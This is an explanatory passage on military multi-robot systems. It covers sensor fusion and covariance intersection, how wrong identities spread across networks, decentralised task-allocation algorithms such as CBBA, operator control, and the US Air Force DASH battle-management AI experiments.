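A serial number on each report would catch exact copies, but nodes usually exchange tracks that already combine many reports. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, IEEE Control Systems Magazine, 2024) explains that the volume of data exchanged quickly makes it impossible to record which sensor supplied what. Errors can also be correlated without any copying, for example when two nodes rely on the same map, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Graf (2026) writes in *Source-Resolved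 Collective Cognition in Robotics* that the assumption of independence "fails routinely" when several machines share their estimates.

Designers can sometimes prevent double counting at the start. In *Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Bearing-Only Localization in GPS Denied Environments* (2026), several drones set out with the same initial estimate of a target's position, and each carries only a share of that information. With four drones and equal shares, each would start with four times the variance, so merging their results would count the initial estimate once. This works because the drones don't need to communicate in flight and their estimates are merged only at the end. It would be much harder in a network that exchanges tracks for hours.

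### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a way to merge estimates without knowing how their errors are related. Its inventors, Julier and Uhlmann, in *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components*, a US patent, describe an average whose weights have to add up to one:

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂², with w between 0 and 1

Combining two 10-metre estimates gives 10 metres for every choice of w. Four copies of one report also give 10 metres, so repeating a report no longer adds confidence. However, two independent 10-metre estimates also stay at 10 metres instead of improving to 7.1. For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, the method keeps the better estimate.

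Covariance intersection does better when the sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose one aircraft locates the truck to within 2 metres east–west but only 20 metres north–south, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 2.8 metres in both directions, compared with 2.0 if the software could safely assume that the two errors were independent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are correlated. A tighter bound may exist for three or more estimates.

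A node usually knows something about how the errors are related, though, and Julier and Uhlmann use that to recover some precision. A node can apply the ordinary formula to measurements from its own sensors, whose errors are independent of its existing estimate, and use covariance intersection only for tracks that arrive over the network. They also describe a split version, which keeps the independent part of each estimate's error separate from the part that might be shared. Suppose two estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 metres, with a variance of 64 from independent error and 36 from possibly shared error. Merging them halves the independent part to 32 and leaves the possibly shared part at 36, for a total variance of 68 and a standard deviation of 8.2 metres.

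None of this corrects an estimate that was already overconfident. Forsling and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds only if the stated uncertainty of each input is large enough. The simulation by Ahmed and Frémont suggests how far stated uncertainty can fall below the actual error. Their vessel used covariance intersection, yet the published uncertainty of its merged tracks works out at a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 metres, averaged over the three axes, against that median error of 3.5 metres. The likely cause is a fixed offset, which, unlike random scatter, does not shrink when more measurements are averaged. For the container with the largest errors, the drones' median errors were between 4.3 and 4.7 metres, and individual errors varied by only a few tenths of a metre.

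The remedy is to compare claimed errors with real ones. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) did this in simulation, with US Army support, in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. Teams of five ground robots and five drones each followed a zigzagging target. The ground robots measured range and direction with lasers, while the drones' cameras measured only direction. Every sensor had a small fixed bias as well as random noise. The tracker drew an ellipse around each estimate that was supposed to contain the target 90% of the time, but in the mission the paper illustrates, the ellipses frequently missed it.

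The robots then went through ten rounds of 300 missions, adjusting their ellipses after each round by comparing them with the target's recorded path. With these adjustments, in more than 90% of missions, at least four of the five robots of each type kept the target inside their ellipses at every update. Unadjusted ellipses did much worse. Adjusting each robot separately gave smaller ellipses, but the ground robots' results briefly fell below the 90% goal because one robot's adjustments change the tracks of the others.

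This is good evidence that a team can learn how wrong its tracks are if someone knows where the target really was. The true position is easy to record on a test range but rarely available for an enemy. The guarantee also covers only missions like those used for the adjustment, and an opponent has good reason to behave differently.

### How a wrong identity spreads

The same fault affects identity, where it is more dangerous because the label "hostile" can change what the officer decides, while a position error of a few metres may not. Julier and Uhlmann give an example. A node that reads reconnaissance photographs passes on an unclear feature. A second node, which estimates troop positions, sends out a low-confidence warning that the feature might be a tank battalion on the move. Nothing in the warning shows where it came from, so when it gets back to the first node, the software there checks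 the photographs, finds the same feature and reports the battalion with high confidence. The second node treats this as confirmation, although both reports rest on the same ambiguous photograph, and calls for an aggressive response.

In the harbour, suppose the aircraft's camera software starts from even odds and becomes 80% confident that the truck is a hostile launcher, which is odds of four to one. If the aircraft, the vessel and the ground vehicle all report "hostile, 80%" and the command post's software treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the odds to 64 to one, or 98.5%. But if the vessel and the ground vehicle only repeated the aircraft's classification, the right figure is still 80%. Weights that add up to one also work here, because giving each report a weight of one third leaves the odds at four to one.

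Correcting the error is also hard. If the aircraft gets a better look and changes its classification to "ambulance", the other two nodes will still hold the old classification. Unless their tracks record where that classification came from, the software cannot withdraw it, and the correction looks like one report against two. In Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition jets and shot them down, killing their crews.

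Separate sensors can also share a fault. Three aircraft that photograph the truck from three sides have independent views, but if they run the same classifier, they may all misidentify an unusual vehicle in the same way. This is most likely with objects unlike anything in the training data. Ahmed and Frémont note that images taken from drones over the sea differ from ordinary ones because of reflections, haze and a faint horizon. Their detector missed none of the containers in its test and 99.8% of its detections were correct, but it was trained on only five types of container and the sea was simulated. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how it would label a lifeboat in real waves. A high confidence score doesn't show that an object is familiar, so a different kind of evidence, such as radar, intercepted radio signals or a person nearby, is often more useful than another camera.

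### Old reports, wrong clocks and mismatched maps

A track starts to go out of date as soon as the sensor stops observing the target. The software can move the track forward at the last known speed, but it should also increase the stated error. If a mobile launcher's speed is uncertain by 5 metres a second, 40 seconds without a sighting adds about 200 metres of uncertainty along the road. A display that still shows an error of "10 metres" understates it by a factor of about twenty. Trackers therefore usually delete a track after a set time or when its uncertainty gets too large, but the launcher can then disappear from the screen while it is still on the road.

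Clock errors shift positions too. If two nodes' clocks differ by half a second, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour appears about 8 metres out of place, and a jet moving at 250 metres a second appears 125 metres out. A compass error of one degree shifts the reported position of an object five kilometres away by 87 metres. Maps built on different reference systems can disagree by more than a hundred metres. These errors are steady, so they don't average out. They can make one object appear as two tracks or merge two objects into one, which could put the launcher's label on an ambulance driving close behind it.

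Engineers can find some of these faults by checking whether new measurements are repeatedly further from the predictions than the stated errors allow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends treating any persistent mismatch as a sign of a missed correlation, a timing error or a wrong model of the sensor's noise. A person may still have to work out what caused the mismatch.

### What the supervisor's display has to show

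An officer who sees only a red symbol marked "launcher, 98%" has no way to discover any of these faults. For the truck, a more useful display would show something like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Camera on the aircraft; the vessel and ground vehicle are repeating its report |
| Age | Last seen 40 seconds ago; position is now a prediction |
| Independent sensors | One |
| Position error | 10 metres when last seen, about 200 metres now |
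| Missing evidence | Radio sensor listened and heard nothing; no radar has covered the road |

The last row has to distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that never happened. If a radio sensor in range detects nothing, that is weak evidence against a launcher. A lack of radar coverage is no evidence either way, but the officer can respond to it by sending something to look.

An AI can improve users' decisions by showing doubt, but they may not like it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a non-military experiment in which 210 people, in five groups of about 42, judged placements on a board with an AI's help. One group got generic messages from the AI and accepted almost everything. The people who got hedged messages or could see the board made the best decisions, but found the work least smooth. The generic group rated how well the AI had understood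 the "Helper" in the task at 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the hedged group and 3.30 for those who could see the board. A military buyer who chose a display by how much operators liked it could easily pick the one that produced the worst decisions.

A confidence figure should also be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds, judged which colour was most common, and could change their answer after seeing an AI's answer and confidence. Four of the five AI assistants were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and people did better when it separated them well. By the same logic, if a classifier reports 95% for every truck, the officer can't use that figure to decide which one to check.

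There is less evidence on how to fit all this onto a military screen, and it is mixed. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) found that users understood the situation best when they could always see probability labels without hovering over a symbol. The study was small and compared only two designs. By contrast, an Australian defence review by DST Group reports that people did worse in a target identification task when a symbol showing uncertainty also carried a written confidence than when it appeared alone, perhaps because there was too much to take in. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) mentions an earlier radar study in which deliberately degraded icons helped people identify contacts. A design that might reconcile these findings would blur or fade the symbol as a track ages, mark single-source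 tracks on the symbol itself, and put the rest of the table in a panel that opens before the officer can approve a strike. It would still need testing with officers who have many tracks to watch and only seconds for each.

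## How machines divide tasks among themselves

Once the nodes share a picture of the battlefield, task allocation software assigns jobs to vehicles. It usually scores each pairing of vehicle and task, then searches for a set of pairings with a high total score. For a small team this can take less than a second, but one changed score or missing message can change the jobs assigned to several vehicles.

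### Scores, limits and the best total

On a quieter day at the harbour, the force has three jobs that involve no weapons: surveying a beach, relaying radio messages, and inspecting a vessel, in this case a cargo ship anchored outside the port. Each of the three uncrewed vehicles can take one job. Their scores are:

| | Survey the beach | Relay messages | Inspect the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8 | 9 | 5 |
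| Ground vehicle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Surface vessel | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Designers choose what goes into a score. If the relay is worth 10 points, the aircraft has a 95% chance of keeping it running, and the flight uses fuel worth half a point, the aircraft's score is 10 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 9. Designers can also set limits, and the software discards any plan that breaks one, however high its score. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes OPS-USERS, a test system in which one person supervises several vehicles. Its planner can choose when each vehicle refuels but can't let one run out of fuel.

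In mathematical terms, the software looks for the allocation that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is vehicle i's score for task j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle i takes task j and 0 if it doesn't. When each vehicle takes at most one task and each task needs only one vehicle, the x values for any one vehicle, or any one task, can't add up to more than 1.

A central computer that holds all nine scores can compare the six possible allocations and pick the best. The aircraft surveys the beach (8), the ground vehicle relays messages (7) and the surface vessel inspects the ship (8), for a total of 23. For larger teams, a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one allocation without trying every combination. The problem gets much harder when each vehicle has several tasks to do in order, because how hard each one is to reach depends on where the vehicle has just been.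 Planners for large problems like this usually accept a good answer instead of the best one.

The best method also depends on what the designers want to minimize. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated four robots that had to visit ten targets on a grid. With perfect communication, a method called HIPC gave a median of 51.5 steps of travel for the whole team and 40 for the busiest robot. Another method, DMCHBA, gave 70 steps for the team but only 22.5 for the busiest robot. A commander would therefore prefer HIPC when fuel is short and DMCHBA when time is short.

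### Auctions and the consensus-based bundle algorithm

In an auction, each vehicle works out its own scores and sends only its bids. The simplest kind accepts the highest bid first. The aircraft gets the relay with 9, the surface vessel gets the ship with 8, and the ground vehicle is left with the beach with 3, for a total of 20. Swapping the tasks of the aircraft and the ground vehicle would lower the aircraft's score by one point and raise the ground vehicle's by four.

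An auctioneer can correct this by putting a price on the contested job. If the relay costs 2 points, the aircraft would net 7 from it, less than the 8 it gets from the beach. The ground vehicle would net 5, still more than its 3 for the beach, so they swap and the total rises to 23. But finding a price that works takes extra rounds of bidding, and the auctioneer is a hub that the enemy can jam or destroy.

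Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, did without the auctioneer. In their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), each vehicle keeps its own table of the highest bid it knows of for every task and which vehicle made it. The vehicles then go through these steps:

1. Build a list. Each vehicle adds the task that would raise the score of its own plan the most, provided it can beat the highest bid in its table. It then looks for a second task to add, and so on until its list is full.
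2. Bid. The bid for each task is the amount by which that task raises the plan's score.
3. Exchange bids. Neighbours compare tables and keep the highest bid for each task. In versions for unreliable networks, timestamps help them to tell new information from old.
4. Give up lost tasks. A vehicle that finds a higher bid drops the task, along with everything it added to its list afterwards.
5. Repeat until an exchange changes nothing.

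In the harbour example, where each machine's list holds one task, the aircraft first bids 9 for the relay, the ground vehicle bids 7 for the relay, and the surface vessel bids 8 for the ship. After the machines exchange bids, the ground vehicle gives up the relay because the aircraft has outbid it. It can't beat the vessel's 8 for the ship either, so it bids 3 for the beach, which no other machine has bid for. The next exchange changes no bids, so all three start work. The winning bids total 20, as in the simple auction.

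The fourth step matters when lists are longer. Suppose the aircraft can take two tasks. It adds the relay to its list with a bid of 9, then the beach with a bid of only 5, because it would get there late after doing the relay. If a second aircraft outbids it for the relay, its bid for the beach is also out of date, because it could now go straight there. It drops both tasks and bids 8 for the beach.

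Choi and colleagues proved that the vehicles always reach an allocation without conflicts, and that its total score is at least a certain share of the best possible total. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives that share as 50%. The harbour allocation reached 87% (20 out of 23), but results close to half are possible. Suppose one vehicle scores 10 for the relay and 9.9 for the beach, and another scores 9.9 for the relay and 0 for the beach. If the first takes the relay, the second is left with the beach and the total is 10. Swapping the tasks would give 19.8. A later algorithm guarantees 63% for some kinds of score, according to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024).

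These guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold on a battlefield. One is that a task never becomes more valuable because the vehicle has already taken another. Photographing the ship's two sides would break this rule if the photographs were worth little separately but a lot together. Bids must also be able to travel between every pair of vehicles, directly or by relay. Standard CBBA gives each task to a single vehicle, so a job that needs two at once requires an extension such as the consensus-based grouping algorithm described in *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

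The 50% also refers to the scores the vehicles use, which may be wrong. Choi and colleagues showed that vehicles can settle on a conflict-free allocation even when their information about the situation differs. This helps keep a team working, but it means an officer can't treat a conflict-free allocation as a sign that the vehicles' information is correct.

### When bids don't arrive

If jamming cuts off the ground vehicle before the bidding starts, it never receives the aircraft's bid of 9, so both vehicles take the relay. The surface vessel inspects the ship, and no vehicle surveys the beach. The second relay adds nothing, so the useful score falls to 9 + 8 = 17. Better optimisation on the other two vehicles wouldn't help if it ignored the ground vehicle, because 17 is the most those two can score by themselves.

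If the aircraft's software had all nine scores, it could predict that the ground vehicle would probably take the relay. The aircraft could then survey the beach instead, and the team would score 23 without exchanging any bids. HIPC and DMCHBA both use this idea. Each robot plans for its teammates as well as itself, then carries out its own part of the plan.

Lott and Honary tested how well different methods work when messages are lost. They gave each method 100 attempts to divide ten targets among four robots, and counted an allocation as stable if it then stayed the same for ten more rounds of messages. With perfect communication, a version of CBBA for irregular message timing reached a stable allocation in 98 attempts. When the network lost half of the messages, it reached a complete allocation in 35 attempts and a stable one in nine. A method that evolves plans for the whole team, which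 had produced the best routes under perfect communication, reached a stable allocation in four attempts. HIPC and DMCHBA reached one in all 100.

That perfect record overstates how well prediction would work in the field. The robots stood still during this test, and all of them had the same correct list of positions and targets from the start. DMCHBA sent no messages while it planned, so lost messages couldn't affect it. In full missions, the robots moved and their reports sometimes went missing. When set to shorten the longest route in those missions, HIPC averaged 1.35 wasted visits per mission to targets another robot had already reached, and DMCHBA averaged 1.71. A real force would also have outdated scores. If the ground vehicle had a flat tyre that the aircraft's software didn't know about, the aircraft would go to the beach and neither vehicle would relay messages.

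Sending fewer messages can ease the load on a weak network. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* reports that a version of CBBA in which robots broadcast only after certain events cut communication by 52% and allocated tasks equally well. However, losing a message may do more harm when messages are repeated less often.

### Replanning and the officer's picture of the plan

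Tasks that appear or change during a mission are still a main difficulty for these methods, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026). Losing a vehicle causes similar difficulty. Suppose a mine destroys the ground vehicle while the 23-point plan is running, leaving two vehicles for three jobs. The total is now 16 if the aircraft stays at the beach and 17 if it leaves to take over the relay. The software therefore takes the aircraft off a half-finished survey for one extra point, and an officer who last checked the plan a minute ago still believes the beach is being surveyed. If the force had lost the surface vessel instead, the other two vehicles would have kept their jobs.

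The surviving vehicles also have to delete the lost vehicle's bids. If the surface vessel sinks but its bid of 8 for the ship stays in the tables, the aircraft will not move on to the ship after it finishes the beach, because its own bid of 5 is lower.

Designers can reduce pointless switching by penalizing changes of job or ignoring small gains. OPS-USERS alerted its operator only when a new plan was at least 5% better, according to Clare, Cummings and colleagues in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. A 5% threshold wouldn't have kept the aircraft at the beach, since 17 is about 6% more than 16.

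Robots can replan very often. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists events that can trigger replanning, including new bids, finished tasks, tasks that are no longer valid and recovery from local problems. In Lott and Honary's ten-target missions with perfect communication, the robots running the CBBA variant called their planning software about 108 times per mission, or about 11 times per target. Many of those calls would have left the plan unchanged, but an observer couldn't have checked each one.

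In OPS-USERS, which runs CBBA, the operator approves a list of tasks but never assigns them to particular vehicles. The vehicles can swap tasks without the operator's approval, because this is faster than waiting for it. Cummings and colleagues report that the system could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. An operator who checks the plan every 30 seconds could therefore miss dozens of revisions, and might know which tasks the team is doing but be wrong about which vehicle is doing each one. In the harbour, the operator could then cancel the wrong vehicle's task.

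Asking the operator about every new plan can also backfire, because rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse, as Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial to set how often the system prompted them to look at a new plan, from every second to every 360 seconds. Sessions began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Starting with more frequent prompts still led to significantly lower performance. Many people stayed near the starting interval, with a median of 30 seconds in sessions that began at 30 and 45 seconds in those that began at 45.

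These experiments support limiting how often the software interrupts people. They measured workload, performance and the operators' own ratings, so they are only indirect evidence that operators lose track of which vehicle has which task.

### Learned coordination

In the methods described so far, people write the rules for bidding and choosing. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, software learns from many simulated missions how a team of vehicles should act together. Each vehicle runs a policy, usually a neural network, that turns the vehicle's sensor data and messages into its next action. After a mission, the team gets a reward that measures the result, and the training software adjusts the policies to favor the more successful actions. Training can use information from every vehicle, but in the field each policy has only what its own vehicle senses or receives.

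The harbour example shows why this can be difficult. Suppose the reward is the team's useful score, and the vehicles have settled on the 20-point allocation, in which the aircraft relays messages and the ground vehicle surveys the beach. If only the aircraft switches tasks, both survey the beach and the reward falls to 16. If only the ground vehicle switches, both relay messages and the reward falls to 17. The team reaches 23 only if both switch in the same trial. Random experiments would soon find that combination with three vehicles, but a team of thirty on long missions could stay stuck for a long time.

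When training works, the policies can learn timing and positioning that a list of separate tasks leaves out. The aircraft might learn to circle where it can film part of the beach and still relay messages, or to move towards the ship before the surface vessel runs low on fuel. Policies can also act without waiting for several rounds of bids.

The drawback is that a neural network is less predictable than CBBA. After a CBBA allocation, an engineer can read the table and see that the ground vehicle lost the relay by 7 to 9. A neural network has no such table, and it generally has no guarantee of reaching half of the best score. It may also behave unexpectedly in conditions missing from its training, such as a new kind of jamming. Doubling the relay's priority may require retraining, unless the designers made priorities an input to the network.

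Some researchers combine the approaches. AI-CBBA uses a neural network to help each robot build its list, and *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* reports that robots using it travelled less on average as the number of tasks grew. A person could still read the bids in such a system, but could not easily work out how they were calculated. The 50% guarantee would apply only if the learned bids met the same conditions as ordinary ones. It is hard to say how much better learned methods are overall, partly because Lott and Honary's large comparison left them out.

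DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) aims to develop AI tactics for teams of aircraft that fight beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and have to guess what the enemy will do. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the work is to build models of both sides that include uncertainty and deception and improve with more data, and to develop software that lets the aircraft carry out tactics together in real time. The programme combines several kinds of algorithm, not just reinforcement learning, with feedback from human experts. It starts with crewed F-16s and is due to move to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

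Most flight evidence still concerns single aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board could switch between AI and human control. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". In August, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported that testing would expand to several aircraft over the next 12 to 24 months. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI already routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range and that combat at longer range was the next step.

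Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that uncrewed combat aircraft using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range. This is progress in flying as a team, but it is weaker evidence for learned coordination, because hand-written rules can also produce formations and preset tactics.

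A switch like the F-16's is a good safeguard for one aircraft with a pilot aboard, but it would protect a team less well. If a supervisor switched off one of four aircraft, the other three would still be running policies trained with four aircraft, and they might leave a gap or crowd into the same space. Developers would need to train and test the team with members missing.

### What a person can change

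When software assigns tasks by score, an officer can change a score, set a limit such as a fuel reserve, forbid a vehicle from taking a task, or raise a task's priority, which multiplies every vehicle's score for it. The effects can spread to vehicles the officer wasn't thinking about. In the simple auction, if the officer lowers the aircraft's score for the relay from 9 to 7, the aircraft bids for the beach instead. The ground vehicle then gets the relay, although none of its own scores changed, and the total rises from 20 to 23.

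The next table shows what happens when a central planner finds the best total score. The planner must assign a vehicle to every task, and it can't assign the ship inspection to the ground vehicle, which can't go to sea. Each change starts from the original scores.

| The officer's change | Aircraft | Ground vehicle | Surface vessel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beach | Relay | Ship | 23 |
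| Double all relay scores | Beach | Relay | Ship | 30 |
| Triple all relay scores | Relay | Beach | Ship | 38 |
| Forbid the aircraft to survey the beach | Relay | Beach | Ship | 20 |
| Raise the surface vessel's relay score from 4 to 16 | Ship | Beach | Relay | 24 |

Doubling the relay's priority changes no assignments, but tripling it makes two vehicles swap tasks. In the last row, a change to one score gives all three vehicles new tasks. An officer who only wanted the surface vessel's better radio would also get a poor beach survey from the ground vehicle. Under CBBA with one task per vehicle, the same change would instead send the surface vessel to the relay and the aircraft to the beach, leaving the ground vehicle idle and the ship uninspected.

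Forbidding an assignment is also safer than scoring it zero. If the ground vehicle scores 0 for the ship but isn't forbidden from going, a planner that must assign every task could still send it there. The design of OPS-USERS addressed a more serious version of this problem. The planner normally gave a goal a weight of 0.05 when the operator hadn't selected it, but for destroying hostile targets that weight was zero. A person also had to approve every weapon launch.

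Clare and colleagues used that system to test whether adjustable priorities help. Thirty people each supervised three uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed, and a surface vessel in two simulated 20-minute missions. One group had fixed priorities, another could select one of five goals at a time, and the third could select any combination. The groups did not differ significantly in the area searched, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed. People who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than both other groups, and corrected target labels more accurately than the group with fixed priorities. Only one of the thirty had military experience, and the simulation included no sensor errors, so the results may not apply to a real command post.

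People seem to help more when they add information that the software lacks. In their experiment with OPS-USERS, Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. Operators could, for example, create search tasks in remote areas that the planner would miss because it looked only a short way ahead. The later version, with adjustable priorities, could undo this help: if an operator selected area coverage as the only goal, the vehicles ignored the operator's search tasks and stopped actively tracking the targets they had already found.

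A preview can show such effects before the officer commits to a change. OPS-USERS showed the current plan, the software's proposal and the operator's edited version side by side, and recalculated the edited version after each change. In the harbour, a preview of the last row would show three vehicles changing jobs, and the officer could decide whether to accept a worse survey in order to improve the relay.

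## How the software turns an order into a plan

Task allocation software starts from a list of jobs, but commanders rarely give orders as lists. The harbour officer might order the force to keep the coast road clear until the convoy sails. Staff officers and battle managers normally work out which jobs that involves before any vehicle can bid for one. Since 2022 the US Air Force has been trying to describe their work precisely enough for software to take over parts of it, and it has compared the software's plans with theirs in a series of experiments.

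### The Transformational Model

The Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information each one needs. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, these decisions fall into four areas, which are battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management has 13 decisions, or functions, and the result of each feeds into the next. The model only describes the decisions, and companies write a small separate program, or microservice, for each function.

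The creators of the Air Force's battle management model worried that industry was building sophisticated technology on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works, which could speed up bad decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* reports that analysts who observed headquarters in the Pacific and Europe could describe what the staff did but couldn't tell whether they did it well. Colonel Jonathan Zall, one of the main developers, therefore tried to define the decisions a battle manager must make regardless of current habits and equipment. Zall told Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, that the model was also meant to show which decisions suit machines, so that people could concentrate on those requiring moral judgment.

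Public accounts name at least six of the 13 functions. Three of them are parsing orders and plans, facilitating coordination and collaboration, and improving situational understanding. The other three have fuller definitions, because the Air Force has asked companies to build software for them:

- "Perceive actionable entity" works out which actions against something are "possible, permissible and desirable", in the official wording carried by MilitarySpot. The actions range from attack to rescue and resupply.
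- "Match effectors" ranks the units or weapons that could achieve a chosen effect. An effector can be a missile, a jammer, a ship or a whole formation.
- "Generate battle courses of action" takes one of those matches and adds everything else it needs. A course of action is a proposed sequence of moves that meets the commander's aim.

In the harbour, the first function might list tracking the launcher, destroying it or blocking the road, and drop any action the officer has no authority to order. If the officer wants the launcher destroyed, the second function compares the surface vessel, which would use up a missile, with the ground vehicle, which would have to leave its junction. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice has to depend on the officer's priorities. The Air Force's request for proposals, published on BidNet Direct, allows for such cases by calling for a partial ordering,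 in which some options have no rank relative to each other.

If the officer picks the vessel, the third function adds the supporting moves, such as keeping the aircraft overhead and sending the vessel back to its station afterwards. The matching request on BidNet Direct describes the result as "a web of events" that ends with every participant in a known position.

Three effectors, five firing positions, four start times and five sets of supporting vehicles give 300 courses of action for one truck, most of them nearly identical. The Air Force expected the software to produce more courses of action than people could analyse by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Advanced Battle Management System team, sees the surplus as useful because a commander with several routes ready can switch between them when the situation changes.

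Machine work and moral judgment are harder to separate than Zall's account suggests. Choosing a weapon involves weighing the risk to civilians, so a ranked list of weapons reflects a judgment about how much that risk matters. An officer who picks from the top of the list accepts that judgment, perhaps without realizing it.

### What the DASH experiments measured

The Air Force tests the microservices at two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers watch battle managers work, write or adapt software for one function, and improve it as the battle managers try it in simulated fights.

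The first event, in April 2025, covered "perceive actionable entity". Four company teams and one military team took part. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that American and Canadian staff first ran a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. With AI they made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors at about the same rate as people. The AI run came second, so practice or an easier scenario may account for some of the improvement.

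DASH 2, held in July 2025, covered "match effectors". Six companies and a military team built tools that ranked weapons for each target, and the organisers compared crews working with and without the tools. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem, which is far more than a crew could read in that time.

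The published figures are hard to reconcile. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund said the machines were 16 times as fast. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a ratio of 120. He also said the software produced ten options to the operators' three, which is about three times as many, not 30. One participant put the unaided time at about ten minutes. These numbers may describe different things, such as the software's computing time and the crew's time to reach a decision. The accounts agree that the software was much faster and offered more options, but not by how much.

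The number of options is also a poor measure of how useful they are. Ohlund said that error rates were similar to people's, and that one correction to a vendor's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would include 90 invalid ones.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, seven teams built tools to generate courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. Some were standard Air Force tasks, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a Navy vessel adrift without power. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans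 were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. Most had experience only of air operations. One, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had never worked with electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of the data and networks they knew, because approving new software for the real ones can take months.

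The software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of missile and jammer performance. People under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it. The tool that scored 97% also had an advantage because its developers had put all the tables in a consistent format and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. In a war, many reports would arrive without that preparation.

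The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. Henley's account does not give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or the way the judges decided that a plan was viable. The result is good evidence that well-prepared software can outperform stressed people on unfamiliar problems with clean data, but weak evidence that it would outperform an experienced crew using its own equipment. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The tools also performed only one of the 13 functions.

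A "viable" plan may still be unfinished. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If crews usually have to finish the plan themselves, the 19 minutes should be compared with the total time for generating, checking and repairing it, which the Air Force has not given.

### Errors in plausible plans

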